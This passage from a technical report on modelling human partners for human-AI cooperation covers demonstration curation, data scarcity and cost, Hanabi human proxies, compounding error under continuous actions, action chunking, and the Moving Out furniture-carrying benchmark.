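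The comparison changes both the number of operators and their skill, so it can't show how much harm came from disagreement alone. Smaller subsets help to separate the two. For the square nut, one test added 100 demonstrations by the two least experienced operators to 100 by the two best. Success fell from 58.7% to 46.7% for a robot without memory, but rose from 66.0% to 73.3% for one with memory.

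### Selecting better demonstrations

If messy recordings do harm, an obvious remedy is to remove them. Hejna and colleagues score each demonstration by how much it contributes to the mutual information between states and actions,

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S).$$

The score is high when actions vary overall but are predictable from the state. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a robot that made the same movement everywhere would be perfectly predictable. Filtering by this score improved results on robomimic by 5% to 10%.

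*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much each demonstration reduces prediction error on a small set of good examples. Its method beat earlier ways of selecting data by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots. However, the simulated test started with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, and recognising failures is easier than choosing among people who all succeed in different ways.

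*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder choice on robomimic's six-operator recordings, all of which were successful. For the square nut, a robot trained on the shortest half of the demonstrations succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for all 300. No selection method did significantly better than using all the demonstrations, but the two best averaged 82.4% and 82.0%, so a small benefit is still possible.

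Some scores also don't measure what they seem to. One score meant to capture smoothness ranked the square-nut demonstrations almost exactly by length. Xu and colleagues proved that scrambling the order of the robot's positions would not change this score. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that scores based only on actions miss structural defects that make robots perform worse. It also points out that an unusual demonstration isn't necessarily harmful.

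The way researchers test a robot can reverse the result. When Xu and colleagues reported the best score from any point in training, with 50 trials each time, removing the longest quarter of the demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested the final version with 200 trials, success fell slightly, from 80.5% to 79.5%. The best of many noisy scores often overstates how well the robot performs. Mandlekar and colleagues also reported the best score from training, so small differences in their table should be read with caution.

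In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep every demonstration but even out the speeds. Two operators may move an arm along the same path at different speeds, so a robot that learns movements in fixed lengths of time gets conflicting examples. The researchers trained a network to predict the usual speed in each situation, then sped up or slowed down the recorded movements to match. Across four tasks, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 means completing every step. Using 2.5 times as much pre-training data had about the same effect. The method doesn't change the paths, because differences between them can reflect real strategies.

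These experiments measure data quality by how well the robot performs, but a model of a teammate has to predict what people do, including their clumsy moves. Removing the slowest demonstrations may improve the robot's performance while making a model of human behaviour less accurate. The model also has to capture people's speed, since an agent that waits for its partner at the pot has to predict when the partner will arrive.

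### Variety can also help

Tidying recordings may also remove examples of how to recover. If every demonstration follows nearly the same path, a robot that drifts away from it has nothing to imitate.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, tested this by controlling how much the paths varied. They measured variety as

$$H_G = \ln d_{\text{eff}} + \ln \sum_j \lambda_j,$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which the paths differ and the $\lambda_j$ measure how large those differences are. When a real robot stacked cubes, success rose with variety up to a point and then fell, as the robot began to confuse incompatible approaches. For two easier tasks, opening a drawer and putting a toy in a basket, more variety only made things worse. In simulation, the best amount of variety was lower when the robot had more demonstrations. Luo and colleagues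 explain that a large data set already covers many starting positions, so extra variety adds confusion without adding much coverage.

Choosing demonstrations purely for variety can lead to much lower success than choosing them at random. When Xu and colleagues kept only the quarter with the most distinctive paths, the success rate with the square nut was 41.7%, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter. The selection included 51 demonstrations by less skilled operators and only two by the most skilled. Skill can't fully explain the results, though, because two other selections had identical mixtures of skill but led to success rates of 47.0% and 58.0%.

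*EgoVerse* (2026) comes closer to the problem of modelling a teammate, because it measured how well a model predicted the movements of people who weren't in its training data. With total recording time fixed at two hours, adding demonstrators steadily reduced the error for folding clothes. In a related experiment on the more constrained task of placing a cup on a saucer, four demonstrators worked slightly better than eight.

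A human model may also need to make mistakes so that the agent can practise recovering when its partner abandons a plan or blocks a doorway, as a real person might.

### How far to trust one person's record

An agent that has a short record of its partner and recordings of many other people can combine them. It gives the partner's own average a weight of

$$w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

and the population average a weight of $1-w$. Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has seen the partner make the choice, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one person's choices around their own average, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of those averages across people.

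Suppose a choice between left and right is close to even, so $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and people's averages typically differ from the population's by 0.1, so $\tau^2 = 0.01$. The ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 25, so after 25 observations the partner's own average gets a weight of one half. If the partner went left on 16 of those 25 trips (64%) and the population average is 50%, the best estimate is 57%. Either average alone would typically be wrong by 0.1, and the combined estimate by about 0.07.

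If the partner's habits drift, as they did for the cook whose best window was 17 decisions, only the last 17 trips may be usable. The weight is then $17/42$, or about 0.4, however long the pair play together. It should be a little lower, since even those 17 trips are slightly out of date.

Repeated mistakes reduce the weight further. If the partner's choices come in runs of five identical trips, 25 trips carry only as much information as five independent ones, and the weight falls to $5/30$, or 0.17. An agent that treated every trip as independent would give the record three times the weight it should.

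Recognising a hidden plan has the opposite effect. Suppose the partner goes left 90% of the time when planning to fetch a dish and 10% of the time otherwise, and the agent learns to recognise the plan. The variance within each condition is then 0.09, so the ratio falls to 9 if people still differ by as much as before. Drift leaves only 17 usable trips, so each condition has eight or nine, but the weight rises to about one half. Without recognising the plan, the agent would need 25 usable trips to reach that weight.

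## How much human data is there, and how far can a little be stretched?

An agent can combine its partner's record with a population average only if somebody has recorded the population, and few teamwork tasks have many recordings. Even for Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues had only 12 to 17 usable games between people in each of their five kitchens. They trained one human model on half of these games and a second on the other half, to stand in for people in tests. Each model learned from about eight games, or six in Forced Coordination.

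### Why recordings of teamwork are expensive

Recording two people playing together requires both to be free at the same time. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people recruited online played Overcooked with artificial partners. A separate group played with an expert human, but it had only eight people because those games had to take place in person.

Researchers then discard some of what they record. Carroll and colleagues removed games that ended early and games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could have managed alone. They later had 60 people play five games each with their agents, and discarded 41 of those games, or about one in seven, because some participants had done nothing and others seemed to be testing the agent's limits by getting in its way. Such exclusions can change a result. The agent trained with a human model did significantly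 better than the self-play agent when the uncooperative games were excluded (p = .01), but not when they were included (p = .06).

The share of participants lost varies widely between studies. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), a study of group cooperation, kept 236 of its 366 entrants in the final sample. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) kept 68 of its 71 Overcooked players.

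Recordings also go out of date when the task changes, or when the agent does, because people adapt to it. For *SIGMACOLLAB*, Bohus, Andrist and colleagues (2025) recorded 21 people doing jobs such as fitting wheels to a skateboard while an AI agent in a mixed-reality headset guided them. They changed the language model setup behind the agent twice during the study, the first time because it responded slowly, so even this small data set covers three versions of the agent.

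Bohus and colleagues also excluded 10 of 95 sessions because of crashes and performance problems. Each participant received $75, so payments came to about $115 per hour of recording kept, not counting the time of the researcher who monitored the sessions.

The largest collection of recorded teamwork in this report comes from Hanabi, because enthusiasts already play it on the website hanab.live. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues gathered 147,621 games from the site and released 3,079 of them (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025).

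| Data set | People | Amount kept | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Pairs recruited online | 76 games, about 90,000 steps | Six choices per step |
| Hanabi, full set | Players on hanab.live | 147,621 games, about 9.4 million moves | Hint, discard or play, in turn |
| Hanabi, open part | Players on hanab.live | 3,079 games, about 190,000 moves | Hint, discard or play, in turn |
| *Moving Out*, fixed objects | 36 students | Over 1,000 joint demonstrations, about 8 hours | Continuous movement, 10 readings a second |
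| *Moving Out*, varied objects | 4 experts | 720 joint demonstrations, about 6 hours | Continuous movement, 10 readings a second |
| SigmaCollab | 21 adults, each with an AI agent | 85 sessions, nearly 14 hours | Hand movements and speech |

Recordings of people acting alone can be far larger. Ego4D contains over 3,000 hours of first-person video. But Bohus and colleagues point out that such collections generally show a single person, so a model can't learn from them how partners respond to each other.

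A data set can also cover far fewer people than games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) used 425 games from hanab.live, which came from only 155 players in 95 pairs. Players on the site learn a published set of strategies called the H-group conventions, so their games are weak evidence of how a beginner would play.

### What it would cost to train with a person

An agent could in principle learn by playing with people directly instead of from recordings. Zhang and colleagues paid their 73 Overcooked players an average of $19.46 an hour. At that pay, if a person takes five actions a second, ten million steps would take about 556 hours and cost about $10,800. A billion steps would take about 55,600 hours, or 28 years of full-time work, and cost $1.08 million.

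Training budgets are often in this range. Carroll and colleagues trained each of their population-trained agents for between 5 and 11 million steps on a single kitchen, roughly 260 to 560 times as many as people had recorded there. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) used 30 million steps for a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. Dizdarević and colleagues used 5 billion for each of their simulated players in the full game. Zhang and colleagues' simulator runs about 30,000 steps a second on one graphics processor, so ten million steps take less than six minutes.

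Five actions a second is also optimistic if session time includes breaks and questionnaires. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a session of about an hour included nine Overcooked games of at most 400 steps each, or about one step a second. At that rate, ten million steps would take about 2,800 hours and cost $54,000.

Cost aside, someone who played for 556 hours would stop being a beginner long before the training ended. Hiring 556 people for an hour each would avoid this, but the agent would never train with an experienced player. Researchers therefore usually build a model from their human data, and the model can play for as long as the training takes.

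### Starting from a competent player

A neural network normally starts with random weights, so it must learn even basic facts, such as that people carry onions to pots, from the scarce recordings. Carroll and colleagues made this easier by describing each state with 64 hand-chosen numbers, including the positions of the nearest onion and the nearest empty pot relative to the player. But somebody has to design such a description for every new task.

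Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, start the human model from a competent player instead. They assume only that people act more like an optimal player than like a random one. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an agent through self-play in many randomly generated kitchens.
2. Copy its weights into the human model.
3. Train the human model on recordings by behaviour cloning.
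4. Train the agent that will work with people as a best response to this model, again in many kitchens.

In one variant, the third step changes only the network's last layer, so the model keeps the self-play agent's way of representing the game.

A simulated person provided the experiment's recordings by playing one game in each of 40 kitchens. The models received the full state as 910 numbers and were tested in five other kitchens. The model that started from random weights never delivered a soup in any of them when paired with a copy of itself. With the new starting point, the model scored much closer to the simulated person. The self-play agent was itself a poor model of the person because it never waited.

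The two cloned models predicted the simulated person's actions about equally well. The average loss was 1.60 with random starting weights, 1.70 with the self-play weights, and 1.61 when only the last layer could change. Yang and colleagues found that the model with random starting weights had a low loss because it predicted "wait" too often.

Two models with the same loss can play very differently. Suppose a person waits half the time. Model A gives waiting a probability of 0.5 and each of the other five actions 0.1, so it doesn't predict where the person is going. Model B also gives waiting 0.5, but gives 0.45 to its top prediction among the other actions and splits the remaining 0.05 evenly among the other four. If that prediction is right 58% of the time when the person does act, both models have a loss of about 1.50. Yet B will often head for the pot, while A moves at random.

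An agent trained with the plain cloned model did worse than one trained through self-play, so a weak human model can be worse than none. Agents trained with the improved models scored highest in almost all of the five test kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. In most of the kitchens, such an agent also did at least about as well as one trained in that kitchen with recordings made there. If this held for real people, designers wouldn't need new recordings for every kitchen.

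This may not hold, because the simulated person suited the method. They always planned an efficient next task and their only fault was doing nothing on half of the steps, so an optimal player was an unusually good starting point for modelling them. Yang and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary tests with two other simulated people who also made random errors, but neither had the persistent habits that real players show. The method also needs a simulator, since self-play in the first stage took 600 million steps.

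### Improving a clone without losing its habits

Regularised reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. It starts from a clone of human play and improves it through self-play, with a penalty for acting differently from the clone. Dizdarević and colleagues built their simulated Hanabi players by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{BC}}(\cdot \mid \tau)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau)\big).$$

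$\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the clone, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $\tau$ is everything the player has seen and done so far. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the policy finds actions that earn more reward. The KL divergence grows as $\pi_\theta$ moves away from the clone, and $\lambda$ is its weight in the total loss.

Suppose the clone chooses equally between two hints. A new policy that chooses them 40% and 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.02. If it chooses them 5% and 95% of the time, the divergence is 0.83. The penalty is therefore small for slight changes but large when the policy gives up something people often do.

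Combining self-play with the penalty makes a limited set of recordings more useful. The recordings mostly show situations that human players get into, and self-play gives the policy practice in others. The penalty discourages the policy from inventing private signals during self-play.

### Building human proxies for Hanabi

Testing every new agent with people is slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge replaces the people with four human proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. In Hanabi, players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each numbered from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. Hints are limited, and a team that plays three wrong cards scores zero.

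Dizdarević and colleagues first cloned human play with a network that remembers the game so far. They also randomly shuffled the colours in the recordings. Hanabi's rules are the same for every colour, so each game can appear in 120 versions without anyone having to play again. They then trained by self-play with the penalty, setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 or 0.3 for two players and 0.1 or 0.15 for three.

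The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, 3 to 4 points more than the clones and close to the human average of 23.09. The improvement was much larger with three players. The clones had scored zero in 66% and 76% of games, while the proxies scored zero in less than 0.5% and averaged about 21 points.

The researchers checked in three ways whether the proxies still played like people:

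- **Playing with clones.** A three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies, so the proxies still understood its conventions. A policy trained without the penalty averaged only 6.93 with proxies, although it had not finished improving.
- **Predicting human moves.** The two-player proxies picked the actual move 63% of the time in games they hadn't seen. This was 3 and 8 percentage points below the clones they came from, so better play came at some cost in accuracy.
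- **Comparing habits.** People in two-player games gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, compared with 45% and 48% for the proxies. People and proxies also knew about equally much about the cards they played.

These checks make the proxies believable stand-ins for typical hanab.live players, but the first is partly circular because each proxy began as a clone. The averages in the third check could match even if individual players were very different. The lowest score in the full data set is 1, so it contains no game in which a team lost all its lives. Good players presumably lose this way sometimes, so the recordings probably omit such games and make people look more reliable than they are. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate test is to have people play with the proxies.

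### What a thousand games were worth

Entrants can train only on the open games and can't download the proxies. They register an experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games over the internet, which stops them from adjusting an agent until it suits these particular partners. An optional second test measures how well an agent predicts human moves.

The researchers tested several methods themselves. For each number of players, the open set has 1,000 games for training and some more for choosing between versions of an agent.

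| Method | Human games used | Two-player score | Three-player score | Two-player prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | – | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | Open set | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Open set | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
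| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 | – |
| Behaviour cloning | Open set | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone | Full set | 22.59 | 18.80 | 5.00 |
| Human proxies | Full set | 22.76 | 20.86 | 0.54 |

Off-belief learning, which avoids arbitrary conventions, used no human games but got the best two-player score among the methods restricted to the open set. Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of it to test. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of partners, in this case 36 self-play agents, each at four stages of training.

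More data helped a great deal. Training the clone on the full set raised the score of its best response by about 3 points with two players and 7 with three. Regularised reinforcement learning gained even more. It produced good proxies from the full set but scored only 12.76 with 1,000 games. A likely reason is that the penalty keeps a policy close to its clone, even when the clone is poor. Two-player clones predicted 46% of human moves when trained on the open set and 67% when trained on the full set.

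Behaviour cloning had the lowest prediction loss of the restricted methods but by far the lowest two-player score, probably because an unfamiliar situation could start a run of mistakes. The best response to a clone predicted human moves very badly but coordinated well, since it was meant to complement people rather than copy them.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, received a written description of each situation. A description of the H-group conventions nearly doubled its two-player score. Even then, its median score was zero, so it lost at least half its games outright but must have averaged nearly 20 points or more in the rest. This suggests that it often understood its partner but made too many fatal mistakes. The researchers ran only 100 games with each version of the prompt, so small differences between these scores mean little.

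*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports newer scores with a bot it labels as coming from the challenge. These may not be directly comparable with the earlier scores, because this bot averages 23.80 points when it plays with itself, more than either official two-player proxy. Off-belief learning averaged 19.70 with the bot, and a coding agent based on GPT-5.5 averaged 13.68. In a setting based on the H-group conventions, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 11.08 to 13.51, but one based on GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 4.88 to 1.36.

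A good score with one human-like partner doesn't guarantee a good score with another. The ranking was very different with a second bot. Off-belief learning averaged only 5.19, while the Claude Sonnet 5 agent with the conventions averaged 12.79.

### Learning about one person from tens of interactions

An agent can't wait for 1,000 games with a new person before adapting to them. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) studies apps that help people keep up something tedious, such as physiotherapy exercises. Such an app has tens to hundreds of interactions to learn what helps a particular person, whereas learning methods in robotics often need thousands. If the app learns too slowly, the person may give up.

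Their solution is to model the person with only 11 unknown numbers. The model describes progress as a chain of stages that ends in recovery. At each stage, the person exercises or doesn't, and someone who doesn't may slip back or give up. The unknown numbers include how unpleasant the exercise is, how much the person values recovery, and a discount factor $\gamma$, which is lower for more impatient people. The app can try to make the exercise less unpleasant, for example by awarding badges, or to raise $\gamma$ by helping the person imagine the future vividly.

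If every session brings progress, the value of carrying on with $m$ sessions left is

$$V = r_g\gamma^m + r_b\,\frac{1-\gamma^m}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_g$ is the value of recovery and $r_b$ is the burden of one session, a negative number. Take an impatient person with $\gamma = 0.5$, $r_g = 10$ and $r_b = -1$, who will exercise only if $V$ is above zero. Suppose the app can halve the burden.

| Sessions left | Value without help | Value with help |
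|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.63 | −0.66 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The help isn't enough with five sessions left, is both needed and enough with three left, and isn't needed with two left. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy for the app always has these three windows, although their positions differ from person to person and some may be empty. The app therefore has much less to learn than if any pattern of help could be best.

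In simulations, planning with this model also produced helpful policies for people whose behaviour was more complicated than the model assumes. But the model's structure comes from assumptions instead of data, and some of them may be wrong. For example, it assumes exponential discounting, so it can't represent someone who plans to walk past a doughnut shop but changes their mind on reaching it. An equally small model of a kitchen partner would also be harder to write, because a cook has many more choices than whether to exercise.

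## Why is human behaviour harder to learn when actions are continuous?

A cook in Overcooked has six possible actions at each step, so a pair has 36 joint actions. Someone steering with a joystick chooses from a continuous range. If the joystick controls two dimensions and a programmer divides each into 20 intervals, one player has 400 possible actions and a pair has 160,000, so most joint actions will never appear in a few hours of recordings.

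The number of possible states grows in the same way. In *Moving Out*, two players carry objects around a room. Six numbers describe where both players are and which way they face. Dividing each number's range into 20 intervals gives 64 million combinations, without counting the positions of the objects. The larger of the game's two sets of recordings contains about 300,000 time steps, so it could cover at most one combination in 200.

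### What smoothness saves

A model needs far less data than these counts suggest, because people usually act in similar ways in similar situations. A player who stands a centimetre further left will steer in almost the same direction, so a model can infer actions in unrecorded states from nearby recorded ones.

The number of examples needed depends on how many dimensions affect the action, $k$, and on how smoothly the action varies with them, $s$ (roughly, how many times the function can be differentiated). With $n$ noise-free examples, the typical error is proportional to $n^{-s/k}$. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses this rate in its analysis. Halving the error therefore takes $2^{k/s}$ times as many examples. With six dimensions, that is 64 times as many if $s = 1$ and 8 times as many if $s = 2$.

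Shared structure reduces $k$. If a player's steering depends only on the distance and direction to the nearest object, two dimensions matter instead of six, and with $s = 2$ halving the error takes only twice as many examples. Cameras have the opposite effect, because a model must find the relevant dimensions among thousands of pixels. On one *Moving Out* map, the best agent delivered 58% of the objects when given exact positions and 34% when given images.

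Smoothness can also cause errors when people act differently in the same situation. Suppose half the players go left around a pillar and half go right. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict the average of the two paths and steer into the pillar. A diffusion policy avoids this by refining random numbers into an action in many small steps. Different random numbers lead to different actions, so the policy sometimes goes left and sometimes right, as people do.

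No model can copy continuous actions exactly. A model imitating a cook who chooses from discrete actions can match the person's choice at nearly every step, but a model imitating a driver will always turn the wheel slightly too far or not far enough. How much these errors matter depends on whether they fade or grow over time.

### How small errors grow

If an error grows by 10% at each step, a drift of one millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps, or ten seconds in *Moving Out*. If errors instead shrink by 10% at each step, the total never exceeds a centimetre, even if every step adds a new millimetre of error.

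Compounding error occurs when a small mistake takes the model to a state slightly outside its recordings, where it predicts less accurately and makes a larger mistake. The problem affects models of humans as well as robots that copy people. After a few seconds of these errors, a simulated partner may push a sofa into a wall in a way no person would, and an agent training with that partner will learn to respond to this behaviour.

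With discrete actions, the damage has a much lower limit. Suppose a clone chooses the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps. The chance of any mistake during the game is at most $\varepsilon H$, and one mistake can spoil at most $H$ steps, so the expected loss is at most $\varepsilon H^2$. With one mistake in 1,000 actions and a game of 100 steps, the limit is ten spoiled steps. The limit grows polynomially, quadrupling when the game doubles in length.

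Simchowitz and colleagues prove that continuous actions can be far worse. They construct problems in which a learner can predict the expert's actions with a typical error of about $\varepsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$ in the states the expert visits. When a simple imitator then acts by itself, its expected loss in at least one of these problems is at least

$$C \min\left\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

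where $C$ doesn't depend on the length of the task. $L$ limits how steeply the imitator's actions change with the state, and $M$ limits how sharply that relationship bends. The first term grows about 130-fold over 100 steps, and the second is a ceiling that the loss need not exceed.

The result is surprising because the tasks look easy. The expert acts smoothly and always does the same thing in the same state. The system is also stable, so the effect of a push fades exponentially, whether or not the expert is steering. The learner has only the recordings, doesn't know exactly how the system responds to actions, and can't practise. A simple imitator is one that acts smoothly, bases its actions only on the current state, and adds the same kind of randomness, if any, in every state.

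Under these conditions the bound applies to any training method, including behaviour cloning. Rounding the actions to discrete values doesn't remove the problem, because the rounding errors can compound too. But the bound describes a worst case, so it doesn't predict how fast errors will grow in an ordinary task.

### Two systems with identical recordings

A simpler example from the same paper shows why the imitator goes wrong. Let $x$ be the imitator's drift from the expert's path and $u$ its correction. The next drift is either $1.1x + u$ or $-1.1x + u$, depending on which of two systems the imitator is in. (The value 1.1 is chosen here for illustration.) The expert never drifts, so recordings from the two systems are identical.

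Close to the path, a smooth policy's correction is roughly proportional to the drift. A correction of $-1.1x$ removes the drift immediately in the first system but multiplies its size by 2.2 in the second. With no correction, the drift grows by 10% a step in both systems, and any proportional correction makes it grow faster than that in one of them. Even the best simple policy may therefore let the drift grow to about 13,800 times its original size after 100 steps.

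In this example, drift grows if the imitator does nothing, but it would fade in the two stable systems used in the main proof. The imitator still has to act in those systems, because it must copy the expert's movements. Simchowitz and colleagues show that any simple policy that copies those movements makes drift in another direction grow in at least one of the two systems.

More complicated policies can avoid this problem. In the one-dimensional example, an imitator with memory can use the result of one step to identify which system it is in, then cancel the drift. An imitator without memory can choose between the two corrections at random, which gives it an even chance of removing the drift at each step. After ten steps it is still off course in only one run out of 1,024, but in that run the drift has grown about 2,700-fold.

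Diffusion policies and action chunking both fall outside the definition of a simple imitator. A diffusion policy's randomness can vary from state to state. In action chunking, a policy plans several actions and carries them out before observing the state again, so later actions depend on an earlier state. Simchowitz and colleagues tested both in a simulation of their difficult stable system. A diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. The cloned policy performed worse as training continued, even though its predictions of the expert's actions improved. Random movement worked better than any of the learned policies because the system damped it.

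Better recordings can also limit the error. If the expert's states are spread widely enough around the usual path, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. This matters most in systems that are unstable without the expert. For those systems, the researchers prove that a learner with only the usual recordings can see its error double at each step, whatever policy it uses. The proof requires a system with many dimensions, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

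### When chunks and disturbances help

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking can prevent drift from growing exponentially in stable systems. As a simplified example, suppose a flawed policy doubles the drift on each step where it observes and reacts, while drift shrinks by 20% on each of the remaining steps. If the policy observes at every step, the drift keeps doubling. If it observes only at every fifth step, each chunk multiplies the drift by $2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.82$, so the drift shrinks towards zero.

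With long enough chunks of actions, the error no longer grows with the length of the task. The chunks needn't be very long, but the policy has to execute each one in full without taking a new observation. Predicting several actions and executing only the first gives no such guarantee. The proof assumes that the learned chunks would be stable in some hypothetical version of the system, which ordinary training doesn't enforce.

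In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success, while the number of actions predicted mattered less. The demonstrations came from a trained policy that always acted the same way in the same state, so disagreement between people can't explain the benefit. The robot received target positions, and a fast low-level controller kept the system stable by moving the arm towards them. Chunking severely hurt the performance of a simulated running robot that had no such controller.

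For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues instead add random noise to the actions the system carries out but record the actions the expert intended, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. Some demonstrations must be free of noise, because noise shifts the path the imitator is meant to learn. If the system and policies are smooth, the bound on error then grows only in proportion to the task's length. On the running robot, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly collect new demonstrations.

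Stability may explain only part of chunking's success. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to a robot's action at each state and found that the error didn't reliably shrink, whether the robot finished its chunk or made a new plan.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of action chunking to a combination of reduced compounding error, averaging several predictions, and delays in human behaviour. If someone takes 0.2 seconds to react and the recording has ten steps a second, each action responds to what the person saw two steps earlier. A model of a teammate should therefore take earlier states as input too, even if it never executes a chunk of actions.

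### What changes when there is a partner

The proofs about compounding error and chunking assume one fixed expert and no partner. Applying them to teamwork takes some inference.

To an agent, its partner is part of the system. Suppose an agent helping to carry a table drifts to the left. One partner may follow, while another pulls back hard. Recordings of well-coordinated pairs may contain neither response because neither player drifted far. Like the imitator facing two systems with identical recordings, the agent then can't tell from the recordings how its partner will respond. Remembering how the partner responded would help, but only until the partner's behaviour changes.

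A partner can also change whether the system is stable. A person who overcorrects may amplify the agent's mistakes, while a patient person may compensate for them, so that drift fades without any correction from the agent. If so, whether chunking helps depends on the partner and could change during a game.

Chunking also delays the agent's response to a teammate, because the agent won't react to a change until it starts the next chunk. Suppose the teammate has a 5% chance of changing direction at each step, or about once every two seconds in *Moving Out*. About 19% of four-action chunks will then include a change, as will 34% of eight-action chunks and 56% of sixteen-action chunks.

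The same conflict arises for robots that work alone. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) recommends shorter chunks for tasks with noisy sensors or uncertain movement, such as putting a peg in a hole. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) explains that chance events push a robot off the path its chunk was planned for, so its policy would no longer choose the later actions.

Some newer methods vary how long the robot acts before looking again. In *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026), the robot looks less often during free movement and more often while grasping or placing something. In *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), it predicts the outcomes of several possible chunks and commits only for as long as those outcomes agree. This could suit teamwork if the predictions included the partner, since they would tend to diverge when the partner's next move was uncertain.

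Measuring the trade-off would require pairing people with agents that differ only in chunk length. The diffusion policy in *Moving Out* predicts eight actions and executes four of them, which is 0.4 seconds of movement, but the published comparisons with people don't isolate the effect of that choice.

### Moving furniture with a person

*Moving Out* is a two-dimensional physics simulation in which two players bring objects to a goal area. One player can move a small object alone, two players move a medium object faster than one, and a large object takes both. On some of its 12 maps, the players have to pass objects through a gap or get out of each other's way. On others, they have to decide when to stop their own work and help, or turn a large object together to get it around corners.

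The first of the game's two challenges is to work with unfamiliar people. In place of new human partners, the researchers split the 36 students who had recorded games with fixed objects into two groups, trained one agent on each group's recordings, and had the two agents play together.

The second challenge is to handle unfamiliar objects. Agents train on the four experts' recordings, in which the objects' shape, size and mass varied. The test uses new combinations, such as a large star when the training data included only small stars and large squares.

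The researchers' method, BASS (behaviour augmentation, simulation and selection), starts with a diffusion policy and creates more training data in two ways. It adds tiny errors to the partner's recorded position. It also finds pairs of recordings in which one player starts and ends a stretch of movement in nearly the same places, and swaps the partners' movements during that stretch. For example, if two partners each helped someone carry an object from the door to the table, either partner's movements should suit both recordings. Over 99% of the new recordings were physically possible.

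Matching both ends of the stretch keeps the players' movements compatible. When the researchers required only one end to match, the recordings became more varied, but agents trained on them delivered 36.8% of the objects, compared with 38.3% without swapping and 40.3% when both ends had to match. Medium and large objects count double in these scores. The differences are small, but they suggest that variety doesn't help if the partners' movements no longer fit together.

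While playing, BASS generates four possible actions and predicts the partner's action by running its own policy from the partner's position. The policy can serve as a human model because it was trained on recordings of people. A second network predicts the result of each pair of actions, and the agent chooses the one that brings the objects closest to the goal. Planning takes 69 milliseconds, within the game's limit of 100 per step. Considering sixteen combinations instead of four improved the results slightly but took 210 milliseconds, which is too slow for playing with people.

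The first challenge produced these delivery scores:

| Agent | Partner trained on the same people | Partner trained on other people | Real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 21.3% | 14.3% | – |
| Network with memory | 23.7% | 16.4% | – |
| Diffusion policy | 32.3% | 25.6% | 38.6% |
| BASS | 35.0% | 30.1% | 65.1% |

Every agent did worse with a partner that had learned from other people. BASS lost the smallest share of its score, but with unfamiliar artificial partners it led the diffusion policy by only 4.5 percentage points. Each agent's standard error was about 2 points, so that lead could be due to chance.

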